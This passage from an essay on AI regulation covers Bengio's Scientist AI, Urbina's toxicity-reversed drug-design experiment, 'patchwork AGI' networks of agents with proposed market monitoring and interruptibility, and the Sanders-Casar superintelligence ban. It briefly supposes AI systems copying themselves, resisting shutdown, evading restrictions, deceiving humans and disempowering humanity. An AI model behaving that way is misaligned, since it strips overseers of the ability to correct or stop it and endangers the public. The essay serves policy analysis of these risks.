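| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of serious harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The grid is stable | 95% | 0.1% |
| The grid has a hidden weakness | 5% | 40% |

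The overall chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%. If the operators allow at most 1%, the system blocks the change, even though the chance of harm is only 0.1% under the more likely theory. A system that used only the more likely theory would have allowed the change.

The weak point is that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A short program could do this automatically. The agent's goal would come from the person running it, not from aims the AI developed itself, but the agent would act on the world with all of Scientist AI's knowledge. Bengio's plan therefore needs controls on who can use the system and what they can connect it to, and it faces the same economic pressure towards agents as any other tool.

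### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed how little change a medical tool may need to become harmful. Their narrow system designed possible drugs and normally penalized molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on security, they changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* reports that in less than six hours the system generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as dangerously toxic, including known chemical weapons and many new compounds.

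Urbina and colleagues' demonstration is good evidence that a narrow system can help design a weapon. But they didn't make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted. Someone who wanted to use one would still have to work out how to produce it, get the ingredients and avoid poisoning themselves.

Assessments of biological AI tools reach a similar conclusion. The US National Academies found in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing tools could help design toxins but that none could design a virus from scratch. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of those viruses worked. The researchers had kept viruses that infect people out of the AI's training data. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated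 57 leading biological tools in 2025 and placed 13 in the category of greatest concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and change them.

The danger from these tools differs from the one in the standard argument about superintelligence because a drug-design program has no plan of its own. It won't copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off, and it does nothing further if its user is arrested. Governments already have ways to deal with dangerous users, such as controlling chemicals and screening DNA orders. They would need these measures just as much if general agents were banned.

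A general agent might also make the work easier. Urbina and colleagues were experts who knew their program well, but an agent can run such programs for people with less training, as Claude did in its protein project. Aguirre shares this concern about tools in general. He points out that a person planning a chemical attack today has to find and persuade a team of chemists, and he fears that capable, obedient AI could replace that team. He therefore wants strict limits on which systems companies may release for anyone to modify. He is unsure whether people can manage powerful tools.

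### A general system made of narrow parts

A ban on general systems could also fail if people connect narrow ones. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the combined system "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). Most safety research assumes that a company will build AGI as a single system, test it and try to give it good goals. Tomašev and his colleagues think general ability might instead appear first in a network of agents that trade with one another, none general enough to count as AGI.

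One of their examples is a financial report. An agent takes the order and pays a second agent to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then assembles the report, which no single agent could have produced alone. A network with enough kinds of specialist agents for hire, and an agent that can choose the right ones, could do most of the work that people do at a computer. Drexler's services model is similar, but people direct the services.

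Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to push the market toward networks of specialized models. A company won't pay for the most capable model if a cheap specialized one is good enough, so it has a reason to combine several of them. The resulting network could become an AGI without anyone deciding to build one, and possibly without anyone noticing.

Testing agents individually can miss dangers that arise when they are combined. Suppose one agent finds out who a company's suppliers are, another writes polite payment reminders, and a third sends email. Each is harmless alone and would pass a safety test. Together they can commit invoice fraud, and the agent that writes the reminders may receive no information that would reveal the fraud.

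Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should do business inside controlled markets, with several layers of protection:

- **Market rules.** Each agent has a verified identity and a reputation that it loses if it cheats. Taxes make agents pay for harm they cause to others, and "circuit breakers" stop trading when activity becomes abnormal, as stock exchanges do when prices collapse.
- **Safer agents.** Every agent has to meet minimum standards before it enters the market, including that people can interrupt it.
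- **Monitoring.** Overseers map which agents deal with one another and look for tight clusters that might be acting as a single, more general system.
- **Law.** Owners are liable for what their agents do, insurers charge more for risky ones, and regulators stop any group of agents from gaining too much power.

Market rules and monitoring protect people only if most agents stay inside the market. Many agents already have email accounts, web browsers and payment cards, and their owners would need a good reason to give these up. Proof of identity might give them a reason, if banks and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents. Even then, a criminal could run a private network on rented computers.

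The hypothesis also raises a problem for Aguirre's proposal to combine components. He wants systems in which no part comes close to AGI, only the whole is "both highly general and highly capable", and people can follow what each part is doing. The whole then has two of his three properties, and only human supervision keeps it from having the third. An owner who wants faster results can remove the supervisor without improving any component. A rule applied to each component separately would permit the system both before and after that change.

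### When the definition goes into a law

A criminal ban on superintelligence needs a more precise definition of the term than scientists do, because US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The hardest test of such a definition so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

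The definition changed before the bill reached Congress. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, it covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the version they introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

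The wording affects whether a ban would cover GPT-6 Astra. Astra matches or exceeds most people in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzle games, arguably a broad range of tasks, so the early wording might have banned it. Whether it beats people in *most* domains depends on which domains are counted and on whether "human" means an average adult or an expert. The phrase about easy modification is also hard to apply, because Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply when only the software around it changed.

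The part about disempowering humanity avoids the word "intelligence", but it is no easier to apply. Nobody knows which abilities would be enough to disempower humanity, and testing a system by letting it try would be unsafe.

For this reason the bill also bans six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with even one of the six traits.

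Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. Its best evidence is that the sponsors themselves wrote in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill's penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could be at risk for going ahead with a model that might have one of the traits.

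A court might reject Reason's reading and decide that a model "automates" AI research only if it can do the whole job, which no model has yet been shown to do. But the hacking trait is harder to read that narrowly, and some of the other traits could cover much more than superintelligence. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. Urbina's drug-design program could help with chemical weapons, though it is as narrow as a chess engine. Unless the department or the courts read the list narrowly, the bill could ban programs like these.

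Supporters reply that the law often uses categories that need expert judgement, an argument that Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Drug regulators decide case by case whether a medicine is safe enough, without an exact definition of "safe". The comparison works best for the parts of the bill that would require companies to submit plans for approval, because officials could settle borderline cases in advance. It works less well for the list of forbidden traits, because a company that misjudged whether its system had one could be committing a crime.

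Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. According to Stan, the pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. This clear threshold would spare small medical tools, but dangerous abilities may appear below it as developers learn to use computing power more efficiently.

Some people who want regulation think the bill is too strong. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new AI agency and sees a case for a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which might win Republican votes. Such a bill would avoid defining superintelligence, but according to *Reason*, the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it either.

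The US government has started using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Roll Call reports. An executive order of 29 September then directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order didn't change AI's legal definition. Because the official term now covers even spam filters, while Sanders and Casar use the word for machines that could overpower humanity, any law on the subject will have to define it.

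### What should a rule measure?

Lawmakers could avoid the word altogether and regulate generality, autonomy or particular abilities. Each approach already has a precedent.

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models with "significant generality" that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a practical test, based on how much computing power was used in training and whether the model can produce language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose, even if its training used more computing power than the test requires. California regulates by autonomy when it requires a separate permit to test cars with no driver. OpenAI sets thresholds for particular abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

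A hypothetical system designs enzymes for washing powder. A small language model reads a customer's request and calls two narrow programs, one that generates proteins and one that predicts their shapes. It then orders the best designs from a laboratory without human approval.

A rule about generality would probably exempt this system because it does only one job. Regulators who looked at its parts might notice the language model, but it is too small to worry them. Yet the same three components could design a toxin if given different instructions.

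A rule about autonomy would cover the system, because it spends money and places orders by itself. The company could escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve" 500 times a day, but that person would add little protection unless they had the time and knowledge to refuse a bad order.

A rule about abilities would cover the system if tests showed that it could design dangerous proteins, whatever the company sold it for and whoever clicked the button. This kind of rule comes closest to addressing the actual danger, but it would miss any ability that nobody had thought to test for.

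The three kinds of rule also treat other systems very differently:

| System | Rule about generality | Rule about autonomy | Rule about dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Urbina's drug-design program | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Share-trading program | Exempt | Covered | Depends on the list |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Covered | Exempt | Probably covered |
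| GPT-6 Astra working as an agent | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The proposals also differ in whether a system must meet every condition to be banned or just one. Aguirre would ban a system only if it is highly autonomous, general and skilled, which would allow the drug-design program. Sanders and Casar would ban a system that has any one of six traits, which would cover the drug-design program and perhaps the poker player. Aguirre's test suits the danger of losing control of an AI, because a system probably needs all three properties to take power by itself. It does little about misuse, because a person supplies the goal and the narrow system needs only one dangerous skill.

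Lawmakers could therefore apply Aguirre's test to general agents and add separate rules for narrow systems with dangerous abilities. They would still have to decide whether to test each component or the whole arrangement. That is manageable for the enzyme designer, because one company owns all the parts. In a patchwork of agents with thousands of owners, it isn't clear whom the regulator would test or order to stop.
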